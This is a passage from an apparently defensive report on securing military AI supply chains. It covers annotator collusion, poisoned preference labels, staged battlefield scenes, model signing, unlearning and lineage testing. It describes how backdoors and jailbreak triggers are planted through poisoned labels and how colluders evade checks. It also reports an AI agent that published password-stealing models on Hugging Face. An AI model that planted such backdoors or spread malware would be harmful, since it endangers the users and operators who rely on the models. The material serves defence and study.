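Random assignment also means that honest annotators will box most of the painted tanks, and those examples teach the detector to find them. Even the 5 percent of false labels in the single-annotator case might not be enough to plant a backdoor. Colluders do better if they can control who sees the marked images. Suppose all the footage from one drone goes to a small office where half the staff are colluding. Taking three votes per image would then leave half the targeted images wrong, the same as taking one, and if more than half the staff were colluding, voting would make the result worse. A customer who wants independent votes therefore has to know which subcontractor employs each annotator.

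Reviewers create a similar weakness. If a reviewer has the final say, a dishonest one can delete a correct box that an honest annotator drew. If 5 percent of reviewers collude, 5 percent of the targeted images could be wrong even though someone has reviewed every image.

Gold-standard items cannot expose a colluding labeller if none of them contains the trigger. A colluder who mislabels only painted tanks will label every unpainted one correctly and get the same score as an honest colleague. If a fraction f of the gold items contain the trigger, a colluder who labels n of them has a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of seeing at least one that does. If f is zero, that chance stays at zero however many gold items the company adds. The customer could add vehicles with odd paint or patches to the gold items, but would have to guess roughly what trigger the attacker had chosen.

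Ordinary labelling errors also make sabotage harder to detect. Scale said in its presentation that it produced 35,000 labels a week for one type of imagery. At 95 percent accuracy, 1,750 of those would be wrong, so a few deliberately omitted bounding boxes would probably not raise suspicion.

Logs that tie each label to a person can help separate sabotage from accident. In the three-person example, two honest annotators outvote a lone colluder on about 13.5 percent of the targeted images, or about 19 images for every one the colluders corrupt. An investigator who has kept the individual votes can look for people who repeatedly dissent on the same kind of tank. This pattern is much easier to see when honest annotators rarely make mistakes, so high accuracy in the first round improves security. Logs also let a customer who finds one poisoned image recheck everything the same person labelled.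 On an open platform, though, a log may identify only an account rather than a person.

Close monitoring has a downside for workers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (October 2026) reported accusations that Scale had spied on people who train AI.

The strictest arrangement is to have citizens with security clearances work in a guarded building, on computers with no internet connection. Scale's presentation lists 300 labelling specialists for classified and unclassified work, and Enabled Intelligence specialises in labelling for classified systems. An isolated facility makes it much harder to copy images or swap files from outside, but it does little to stop an authorised annotator from leaving out a bounding box. A clearance investigation may turn up debts or foreign ties, but an adversary can recruit someone afterwards. Programs that use cleared staff therefore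 still need to assign work at random, collect repeated labels and keep logs.

### Poisoned preference labels

Chatbots depend on a different kind of label, in which a person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied an attack in which an annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger to them, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests unless the user includes the trigger.

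Mislabelling 0.5 percent of the data was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75 to 44 percent when the trigger was present. But the chatbot learns from these labels only indirectly, so the attacker had to mislabel about 5 percent of the data for the backdoor to remain after the whole process, in models with up to 13 billion weights.

Corrupting 5 percent of 100,000 comparisons would mean falsifying 5,000, probably too many for one annotator on a large project. In a small military fine-tuning project with 2,000 comparisons, the attack would need only 100. The annotator in this attack also writes the prompts, and so decides where the trigger appears. Honest colleagues can contradict the false labels only if the company gives them the same prompts to judge. Even then, people often disagree about which answer is better, so a dissenting vote attracts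 less suspicion than a missing label on a tank.

Some developers now skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data could be enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained this way, compared with at least 4 percent for methods that use a reward model. They reached the lower figure by choosing the examples with the most influence on training, which would be hard for an ordinary annotator. Their models had about 7 billion weights.

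### Foreign owners and foreign workers

An annotator's employer could also order the tampering or pass the data on. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that foreign investors in US labelling companies could gain access to valuable datasets. They might also learn AI laboratories' trade secrets, because labelling companies often help design the training. If American developers came to depend on suppliers that a rival controlled, those suppliers could poison or withhold the data. The paper gives no example of an owner ordering false labels.

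Hovde recommended requiring foreign investors in American labelling companies to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens such deals for security risks. Hovde also recommended that the Commerce Department use its powers over foreign technology suppliers to keep companies controlled by rival countries away from data for national security and critical infrastructure.

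Checking who owns a labelling company does not tell a buyer where its annotators are. Hovde gives the example of Sapien, which is headquartered in San Francisco and employs labellers around the world, particularly in China. NGA asked Sequoia bidders for a signed certificate about foreign interests, but a certificate about a company does not cover each person who works for it. The Pentagon missed a similar problem in cloud computing. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems for nearly a decade, and top officials said they had not known. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, reported that a new law bars the practice for sensitive cloud systems.

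Another concern is that American data companies sell to Chinese AI developers. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, cited reporting that China's top six AI laboratories spend more than $500 million a year with US data companies, and proposed banning direct sales to listed Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found, in a joint report, that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Scale has a policy against such sales, and Fenkell (2026), writing on its behalf in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, said that other defence suppliers should meet the same standard. Scale has a commercial interest in that standard, which would count against its competitors. Jeans and Cai reported that Scale began a pilot with the Chinese-owned app TikTok in 2022 over its own executives' objections, and ended the talks within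 a month.

A supplier's sales to large Chinese customers could matter to the Pentagon because Beijing could threaten that revenue to put pressure on the supplier. The sales themselves do not involve tampering with anything the Pentagon buys.

Excluding foreigners altogether would have its own drawbacks. Hovde argues that American developers need data from as many places as possible, and that foreign suppliers are acceptable if they care more about their reputation than about obeying their government. The United States can also press Indian companies for better security if they sell mainly to American customers. Some work needs skills that are scarce among cleared Americans. A former Appen manager recalled that the only Somali dictionary his team could find was an Italian one. For such work, a military customer could use foreign speakers for unclassified recordings and have a cleared speaker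 recheck a random sample, though a small sample would still miss a rare trigger.

### Whether annotators should know the end use

Many data labellers want to know what their work is for. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that companies should disclose the client and the purpose, because workers may otherwise find that they have put people in danger. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers have a right to know, especially when the work is morally or politically controversial.

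Full disclosure would be difficult for a military customer because naming the project would reveal what the armed forces are trying to detect and show a hostile annotator which tasks were worth corrupting. Kauffman accepts the need for some secrecy and proposes that platforms let people opt out of weapons and surveillance work when they sign up. The platforms already ask workers about their phones and their taste in music to decide which tasks to offer them. An opt-out would reveal much less than a project name, and fewer annotators would discover halfway through a job that they objected to it, but it would not keep out a saboteur, who could choose not to opt out.

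## Establishing the pedigree of battlefield and coalition data

Accurate labels are of little use on footage of unknown origin. In the armoured-vehicle example, part of the drone video came from an ally, and the contractor needs to know what that video is before paying anyone to label it. A pedigree record contains the facts a later user needs to judge a piece of combat data. For drone video, it needs at least eight entries.

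| Entry | Why a later user needs it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The same tank looks different to a daylight camera and a thermal one | Someone records the operator's screen instead of saving the original file |
| Time | Ties the clip to the weather, the season and other reports | Editing software replaces the recording date with the export date |
| Place | Allows a check against maps, and keeps the same field out of both training and test data | The unit deletes coordinates to protect its position |
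| Collecting unit | Gives an investigator someone to ask, and a way to find everything else from the same source | The clip passes through a chat group and arrives under the forwarder's name |
| Processing steps | Cropping, resizing and compression can remove details | Each company records its own step, or none |
| Labeller | Allows a recheck of one person's work | A company merges several datasets and keeps only the final labels |
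| Classification | Determines who may see the data | Software saves frames as separate pictures without the marking |
| Release conditions | Set which countries and companies may use the data, for what purpose and until when | The terms stay in a contract that the engineers never read |

Large military drones create much of this record automatically. STANAG 4609, NATO's standard for sensor video, allows a file to carry metadata alongside the picture, including the time, the aircraft's position and the camera's direction. Ordinary editing programs often drop this metadata. Many small drones send analogue video without it, so their record is what the crew writes down.

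Processing can also cause errors that look like careless labelling. A tank 20 pixels wide in a frame 1,920 pixels wide is less than 7 pixels wide when the frame is shrunk to 640 pixels. A labeller who sees only the smaller version may miss the tank, and an investigator with no record of the resizing could not tell why the label was missing.

### Ukraine's battlefield datasets

Ukraine has collected a huge amount of combat footage and set terms for outsiders to train models on it. One early collection belonged to OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said it had stored two million hours of footage since 2022 (RNZ, 2024).

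Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs a separate platform, Avengers Labs, which holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the system that Ukrainian forces use to share a live picture of the battlefield. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would make only about 56 hours of video. The ministry said in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that its frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, which implies no more than a few hundred per flight. How the ministry chose the frames therefore matters as much as how many it has. If crews mostly sent in footage of successful strikes, a model would be trained on few well-hidden tanks.

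A third collection, Brave1 Dataroom, runs on Palantir software. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported its January launch. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the collection began with daylight and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed attack drones, and is open to Ukrainian developers who pass a security check. By June, more than 100 companies had access. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes data from different sensors, weather conditions and times of day, so the platform has presumably kept at least part of the pedigree record.

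### Who may train on the data

On 12 March 2026, the Ukrainian government launched a project to give partners access to battlefield data. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026) quotes the prime minister as promising that partners can train models without direct access to sensitive databases. The law firm Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* summarises the rules. The ministry has 30 days to review a company's proposal, and any resulting agreement must set the territory and duration of use, the confidentiality terms, how the ministry will monitor compliance, and whether the company may use subcontractors. Foreign defence authorities can gain access through a treaty or a separate agreement. Applicants to Avengers Labs must not do business in Russia or have owners or managers with Russian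 ties.

Developers send their training code to the platform, which runs it on the data. They cannot copy the footage, as the ministry's inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. DW reported instead that an online portal gave allies "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage, which contradicts both Myronenko and the rules Asters describes. DW may have confused two collections, because its figure and the conversion into 228 years both match what Dmitriev gave for OCHI in 2024.

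Germany reached an arrangement for DELTA data in April, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Britain followed in August and became the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry then invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. One pilot project outside drone warfare combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors", according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The technology could later be used at airports and prisons. A release condition that named only the countries involved would not establish whether Ukraine had agreed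 to such uses.

### How much a user can check

Most of the public information about how the platform is checked concerns security. Myronenko said that the platform follows NIST guidelines and that major firms audit it every year. Such audits can show that outsiders are unlikely to steal or alter the frames, but they do not measure label accuracy. When the ministry announced Avengers Labs, it did not explain who labels the frames or how the labels are checked.

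The ministry gives one measure of performance. It says a system trained on the data, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, detects 70 percent of enemy targets. To calculate that share, someone had to decide how many real targets the video contained. If the system and the human analysts both missed some hidden vehicles, the figure would be too high. The figure also does not show how often the system raises false alarms.

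Keeping the footage on one platform protects its pedigree because fewer people handle the files. But a developer who never handles the frames cannot easily look for decoys or odd markings and has to trust the ministry's checks. Livingstone reported that the ministry also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect people still fighting. Their safety is a good reason to withhold a unit's name and position, even though a buyer would want both.

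A custodian could reconcile the two needs by keeping the full record secret and giving each user a hash of it. In a dispute, an inspector with the right clearance could open the record and confirm that nobody had rewritten it. The custodian would have to add a long random number to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, a user could guess the contents by hashing every plausible unit and map square until one matched.

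Buyers can also get Ukrainian footage from a private company. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), Enabled Intelligence, the winner of the Sequoia labelling contract, offers more than 500,000 hours of labelled video to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, stressed that the footage was not simulated but did not say where the company had obtained it. Customers may learn more in confidence. Otherwise, they would know a good deal about the labelling company but almost nothing about who flew the drones.

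### Deceiving the camera

An enemy can influence training data without breaking into a computer, because the enemy controls much of what the cameras record. Suppose a drone films a plywood tank and a labeller marks it as a tank. The recorded time, place and unit are all correct, and nobody has altered the file. A detector trained on enough of these frames will learn to identify plywood decoys as targets. Camouflage has the opposite effect. If labellers overlook the vehicles under a certain kind of netting, the detector learns to treat that netting as background.

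These frames become valuable if someone recognises the trick and labels it correctly. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres could confuse image-recognition software. Correctly labelled pictures of those aircraft would train a detector to ignore the tyres.

A staged scene could go further and plant a backdoor. The enemy might paint a pattern on ordinary lorries and drive them where drones will film them. This would be clean-label poisoning without any access to the dataset. If the people preparing the dataset kept one frame every five seconds, 200 frames would take about 17 minutes of footage, which an army could stage in an afternoon. But the army could not choose which clips the other side kept or test whether the backdoor worked, and correctly labelled lorries would probably be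 less effective as poison than tanks with missing boxes.

False satellite-navigation signals can corrupt the position in a drone's metadata. This can harm a detector trained on images alone if people use the coordinates to sort or label the footage. For example, if software labels vehicles by matching video to the reported positions of enemy units, a two-kilometre error could cause it to label a barn as a tank.

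The enemy could also plant recordings, for example by leaving a memory card in a crashed drone or posting clips where collectors look. Cheap analogue video links are often unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter could replace the picture before the ground station records it. If the unit that collected a clip is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the enemy planted it.

There is no public evidence that Russia has deliberately used any of these methods to poison Ukraine's training data, but decoys meant to fool pilots can still end up in the data.

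Honest mistakes produce some of the same bad frames as deception. A tired labeller may mistake a troop carrier for a tank, or a camera's clock may be an hour slow. These errors usually share a cause, such as fog or one faulty camera, while deception should cluster around places and vehicles that the enemy wants to protect. A cluster is only a clue, because one careless labeller can produce one too. Independent evidence is better. A thermal camera may show that a "tank" has no warm engine, and a later flight may find splintered wood where a missile hit it. The enemy can defeat the thermal check by putting heaters in its decoys, but this makes them more expensive.

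### What the technical records prove

Cryptographic binding uses a single hash that covers both the video and its metadata. The camera or ground station signs this hash, and any change to the picture or the stated position makes the signature fail. Extracting a short clip would also break the signature, so the software can hash the video in one-second segments, hash those results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains to sign. A user can then check any second of an hour-long video with 12 extra hashes. Compression still changes every segment, so whoever compresses the video has to sign the new version along with a statement of what it came from.

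NATO has two standards for marking who may see a piece of data. STANAG 4774 defines the label, which states the security policy, the classification and any further limits, such as the countries that may receive the data. STANAG 4778 defines how to attach the label to the data, either inside the same file or as a separate record that points to it. The attachment can optionally include a digital signature.

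Content credentials, an open standard that camera and software companies developed mainly for news and commercial pictures, attach a signed history to a file. It can list the camera, each edit and the earlier files that went into the picture. A custody log records the people and organisations that handled the data. Each new entry includes a hash of the one before:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Changing an old entry alters every later hash, so an ally who holds a recent one can detect the change.

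| Record | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed video and metadata | Someone with the key signed this picture with this time and place | Whether the scene was staged, the position was false or the enemy had captured the key |
| NATO label with a signature | The label belongs to this data, and a known party applied it | Where the footage came from, and whether recipients obey the label |
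| Content credentials | The listed tools signed this history of the file | Whether the scene was genuine; a missing history proves nothing, because many programs strip it |
| Custody log | Nobody has rewritten the entries since the ally received its hash | Whether someone made a copy without logging it, or wrote a false entry at the start |

Even a camera that nobody has captured may sign the wrong image. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make Nikon's Z6III attach valid credentials to a picture that should not have had them, and Nikon revoked its certificates. Signing drone data at the ground station keeps the key off an aircraft that may crash behind enemy lines, but it does not protect the radio link.

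NATO labels also become awkward once frames from several countries go into one model. Suppose Britain and Germany may receive one clip, and Britain and Poland another. A cautious rule would release the trained model only to countries that may receive every clip:

R(model) = R(1) ∩ R(2) ∩ … ∩ R(n)

Under that rule, only Britain could have the model, even if just one frame in a dataset of 5 million were for British eyes only. A looser rule requires an official to judge that the weights reveal too little about any one frame to matter. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine takes a political approach, in which the two countries will share the partnership's outputs with other allies by mutual agreement. The declaration is not legally binding.

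### When an ally withdraws permission

Suppose the ally supplied 2,000 of the 20,000 frames that the contractor used to fine-tune the armoured-vehicle detector, and a year later withdraws permission to use them. Deleting the frames and every backup does not change how the detector behaves.

For a simple average, removing one item's influence is easy. If ten readings have an average of 5 and one of them is 14, the average of the other nine is (50 − 14) / 9 = 4. A neural network has no such formula. Each training step changes the weights a little, and the next step starts from the changed weights:

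w_(t+1) = w_t − η × g_t(w_t)

g_t is the step direction computed from the current batch of frames, and η is the step size. An early batch containing the ally's frames changes the starting point for all later batches, including those that contain only the army's own footage. Subtracting the ally's steps afterwards would not remove their influence, because the later steps would have been different without them.

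The dependable remedy is for the contractor to go back to the downloaded model, which was not trained on the ally's video, and fine-tune it again on the remaining 18,000 frames. For a small detector, this takes fairly little computing. The army then has to repeat its acceptance tests, since the new model will make different mistakes. If the ally had supplied the only winter footage, the detector may do worse in snow. Retraining can also miss the video's indirect influence. If the old detector was used to label other frames or train a smaller model, the contractor has to redo that work too.

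Planning ahead reduces the retraining needed when an ally withdraws its data. In a method called SISA, a developer divides the data into groups, trains a separate network on each, and combines their answers. With 20 groups of 1,000 frames, distributing the ally's footage at random would put some of it in almost every group, so almost every network would have to be replaced. If the contractor keeps the footage in two groups, it can discard those two networks and keep the other 18. However, each network learns from less data, and a drone may not have the computing power to run so many.

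Machine unlearning, in the narrower sense, tries to edit the finished weights. One approach trains the model to do worse on the withdrawn frames while keeping its performance on the rest. Another estimates how the weights would have differed without them:

w_new ≈ w + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × Σ ∇L(z)

The sum covers the withdrawn frames z, and ∇L(z) is the direction in which the penalty for z rises fastest. n is the size of the original dataset, and H describes how the slope of the average penalty changes around the current weights. For a network with 50 million weights, H has 2.5 × 10^15 entries, so developers have to approximate it. The formula also relies on the change being small, which is doubtful when a tenth of the data is withdrawn.

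Unlearning is much faster than retraining a large model, but its success is hard to prove. Comparing the edited model with a retrained one requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. A tester can instead look for signs that the model still recognises the withdrawn frames, such as unusual confidence, but failing to find any does not show that the frames' influence has gone. Deployment may even undo the edit, because engineers often compress models to fit them on small hardware. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested language models after unlearning methods designed to preserve their general ability. The models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83 percent after their weights were compressed to four bits each, although a vision model might respond differently.

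The reason for the withdrawal should determine the remedy. If the ally discovers that the enemy staged some of the scenes, the army needs a retrained model, because approximate unlearning could leave a backdoor. If a licence has merely expired, the ally might accept a promise not to train on the footage again. Both sides would do better to agree on the remedy beforehand. The terms that Asters lists for Ukrainian agreements include the duration of use but not what happens to a trained model when that period ends, although an individual agreement could cover this. Such an agreement would also need to set a deadline for replacing copies already installed on drones, some of which may be out of contact for weeks.

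## Proving a model file's identity and ancestry

Retraining from the downloaded model helps only if the contractor has the file that the laboratory released. The contractor can confirm this with near certainty using hashes and digital signatures. It is much harder to establish which earlier models the laboratory started from, and harder still to prove what data it used.

### What the publisher signs and what the buyer checks

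In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, formalised a standard for signing a published model's whole folder, including the weights, the configuration file and any code. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

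According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the buyer first decides whether to trust the signer, then verifies the signature on the manifest. Finally, software hashes the buyer's copy of the files and compares each result with the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the whole model fails verification.

SHA-256 is a common hash function that produces 256 bits. If an attacker changed a single weight in the downloaded vision model from 0.5012 to 0.5013, about half of those bits would flip. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but the manifest's signature would then fail verification, and creating a new signature requires the publisher's key. Finding a different file with the original hash would take about 2^256 attempts.

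A signed manifest does not protect anything it doesn't list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through a model's templates and settings, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent that attack.

A valid signature also means little unless the buyer knows whose signature to expect. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon but performed normally on other subjects. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, under the name "EleuterAI". The AI Incident Database notes that the real developer is EleutherAI. The fake account could have validly signed its upload, and only a buyer who had specified the real developer's identity in advance would have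 noticed that the signer was wrong.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows how to verify the signature on DashCamNet, a vision model for dashcam video. One step is to download the public certificate from NVIDIA's website. An intruder who controlled that site could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so an army would do better to get the certificate once through a separate channel and keep it.

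CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. It also advises buyers to verify the files after download and again just before loading them. For the army, the second check would catch a file that someone had replaced between the acceptance test and installation on the drone.

Other publishers have moved more cautiously than NVIDIA. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's Kaggle site that automatically signs models on upload. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Buyers lag further behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that verification on download was still manual. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) analysed code from 817 public projects that used models with security warnings.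 The recurring patterns they found showed no sign that developers verified where a model came from. Developers who use models with warnings may be less careful than most, but a defence contractor's engineers work with the same tools and defaults.

### Compressed copies of signed models

Quantisation compresses a model to fit a drone's small processor by storing each weight with fewer bits. The laboratory's signature does not cover the compressed file.

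The maker of the compressed copy could sign it, but that would prove only who made it. To prove that it came from the signed weights, someone else has to repeat the compression and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of compressed language models and found that none recorded enough detail for this. The missing information included the compiler and its settings, which can change how the software rounds numbers.

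Following the published description reproduced none of the main compressed files in four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave the same output on every machine they tested and worsened the models' text prediction by only 0.06 percent.

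If the contractor plans ahead, it can remedy this inexpensively by compressing the signed weights itself, recording every setting, and having another team repeat the work. These steps do not help if the laboratory designed the original weights to misbehave only after compression, so the army needs to test both the original model and the compressed one that will be used in flight.

### Why opening a model file can run code

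Many developers save models in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of them can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that uses the operating system to download spyware. That instruction runs as soon as an engineer loads the model.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this opening. Its files contain only a short text header, which describes the size and layout of the weights, and the raw numbers, so the loader has no instructions to follow. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format on the site, but older files remain. Among repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that about 45 percent contained pickle models and 21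 percent contained only pickle models.

Kellas and colleagues also tested four defences on 84 malicious models, some real and some synthetic, and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for certain system calls | 40 | 0 |
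| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits only a short, fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Works out which functions a model needs from its library's source code | 0 | 51 |

The two scanners depend on lists of known dangers, and attackers can use unlisted functions. The restricted loaders are safer but inconvenient, particularly for a vehicle detector. PyTorch's loader rejected all 51 harmless models from the current version of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and PickleBall accepted only 15. An engineer with a deadline will be tempted to turn off the protection. A contractor could instead convert the file to safetensors on an isolated computer and deliver only the converted copy.

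Conversion keeps all the weights, so it also keeps any backdoor in them. A safe weights file can also come with code. A configuration file may point the loading software to Python files in the same folder, and the software will run them if the user has enabled the "trust remote code" option.

### Malicious uploads in 2025 and 2026

Counts of dangerous models depend heavily on how "dangerous" is defined. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face. Its *4M Models Scanned* reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The company flags any model that can run arbitrary code, whatever its author intended, so most of the flagged models may be harmless.

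Proven malware is much rarer. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The article deals with GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers, so malware in other formats would add to the total. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a Windows remote-access program after the model's weights. Later they changed the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. A buyer who checked the first version and then accepted updates automatically would have received the changed template.

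A model's popularity is poor evidence that it is safe. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository became the top trending model on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers may have inflated the count.

In November 2026 the security company JFrog found that an AI agent was publishing models designed to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent ran its own malicious program 14 seconds after the first upload and exposed its operator's credentials. A second upload contained no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. This agent was clumsy, but others like it could try hundreds of names and disguises with little effort.

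### How a model acquires descendants

Developers often build new models from old ones. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models fine-tuned from models with security warnings, including 100 from a single YOLO repository. In the table, w stands for the original model's weights.

| Method | What the developer does | What the descendant inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on new data, giving w + Δ, where Δ is usually small | Most of the original weights, slightly changed |
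| Merging | Blends two models of the same design, for example 0.5w + 0.5v | Part of each parent's weights |
| Quantisation | Rounds w to fewer bits | The same weights, less precisely |
| Distillation | Trains a new model to imitate the original's outputs | Behaviour but no weights |

If a contract bars models from a particular foreign laboratory, a supplier could download one, fine-tune it for a day and sell it under a new name. Neither the name nor the hash would then match anything on the buyer's list. Hugging Face has a tag for a model's parent, but uploaders fill it in themselves. Only 22 percent of the models with warnings in Nguyen and colleagues' study declared a parent, though some of the others may not have had one. An AI bill of materials, a structured list of a system's components, has the same weakness if nobody checks what the supplier wrote.

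### Testing descent from the weights

Training normally starts from random weights, so two laboratories that independently train the same design on the same data will get different final weights. The order of units within a layer is also arbitrary, because swapping unit 3 with unit 8, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 3 in one model to resemble unit 3 in an unrelated model.

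A tester can turn this into a statistical test by measuring how similar the two models' units are in their existing order, then shuffling one model's units 999 times and measuring again. If the existing order gives a higher score than every shuffle, the p-value is

p = 1 / (999 + 1) = 0.001

This means that two independently trained models would produce such a result only about once in a thousand tries.

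Shared ancestry can remain detectable after extensive further training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) still found it in Llemma, a version of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as in the original training. The army's fine-tuning on 20,000 frames would presumably change a detector far less.

A supplier could try to hide that a model was derived from a parent model by shuffling its units before delivery. This defeats a simple comparison, but a tester can first pair up the most similar units in the two models and then check whether they are more alike than chance would explain. Changing the network's design makes matching harder, especially if only some layers came from the parent.

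Training gives many unrelated networks some of the same structure, which is another source of error when comparing them. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, removed this shared structure before comparing what was left. On their benchmarks, the method perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantised descendants from independent models (ROC-AUC of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance). It also correctly classified three of ten public models as relatives of Llama 2 and the other seven as unrelated. The benchmarks used fairly small networks, and ten public models are too few to establish an error rate for procurement.

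The method classes distilled models as unrelated to their teachers, which is correct for weights but could mislead a buyer. The distillation experiments described earlier showed that a student model can learn a backdoor from its teacher's answers. If the method finds no relation between two models, the buyer can therefore rule out copied weights but not copied behaviour.

### Testing descent from the outputs

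If a supplier sells access only through an online service, the buyer has no weights to compare. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes sending many varied prompts to the suspect model and the alleged parent, and comparing their answers. Unrelated models also give many of the same answers, because a prompt like "the capital of France is" has one sensible continuation. The tester therefore needs a control group of unrelated models.

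Suppose the suspect model and its alleged parent choose the same next word for 620 of 1,000 prompts, while the control models each agree with the suspect on between 480 and 520. The excess is strong evidence of descent. If heavy fine-tuning had reduced the 620 to 525, the test would be inconclusive. Poorly chosen controls could lead to a false accusation, for instance if the suspect and the alleged parent had trained on the same specialised text and none of the controls had.

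The original developer can run a more rigorous test using the order of its training data. Language models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model predicts the developer's later documents consistently better than its earlier ones, it probably inherited that pattern, because an independent model's performance would be unrelated to the developer's shuffled order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests for this. They require either a great deal of the suspect model's text or the retraining of several models. They also require a record of the training order, which developers may refuse to disclose because of copyright claims or competition. The paper suggests disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

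Developers can also train a fingerprint, a secret question and answer, into a model before releasing it. If a suspect model responds to a meaningless string with the developer's chosen phrase, it is probably a descendant. A fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor, and further training, merging, or a filter that blocks odd prompts weakens it as it would other backdoors. Fingerprints help a buyer only if the original developer planted one and is willing to run the check.

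A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as favoured at each step and nudges the model towards those words. About 100 words in a 200-word passage of ordinary text would be favoured, and the probability of at least 130 by chance is less than 1 in 50,000. Paraphrasing the text weakens the pattern, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off a watermark that the surrounding software adds. This design does not work for a vehicle detector, which produces boxes and labels.

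### Proving what data went into a model

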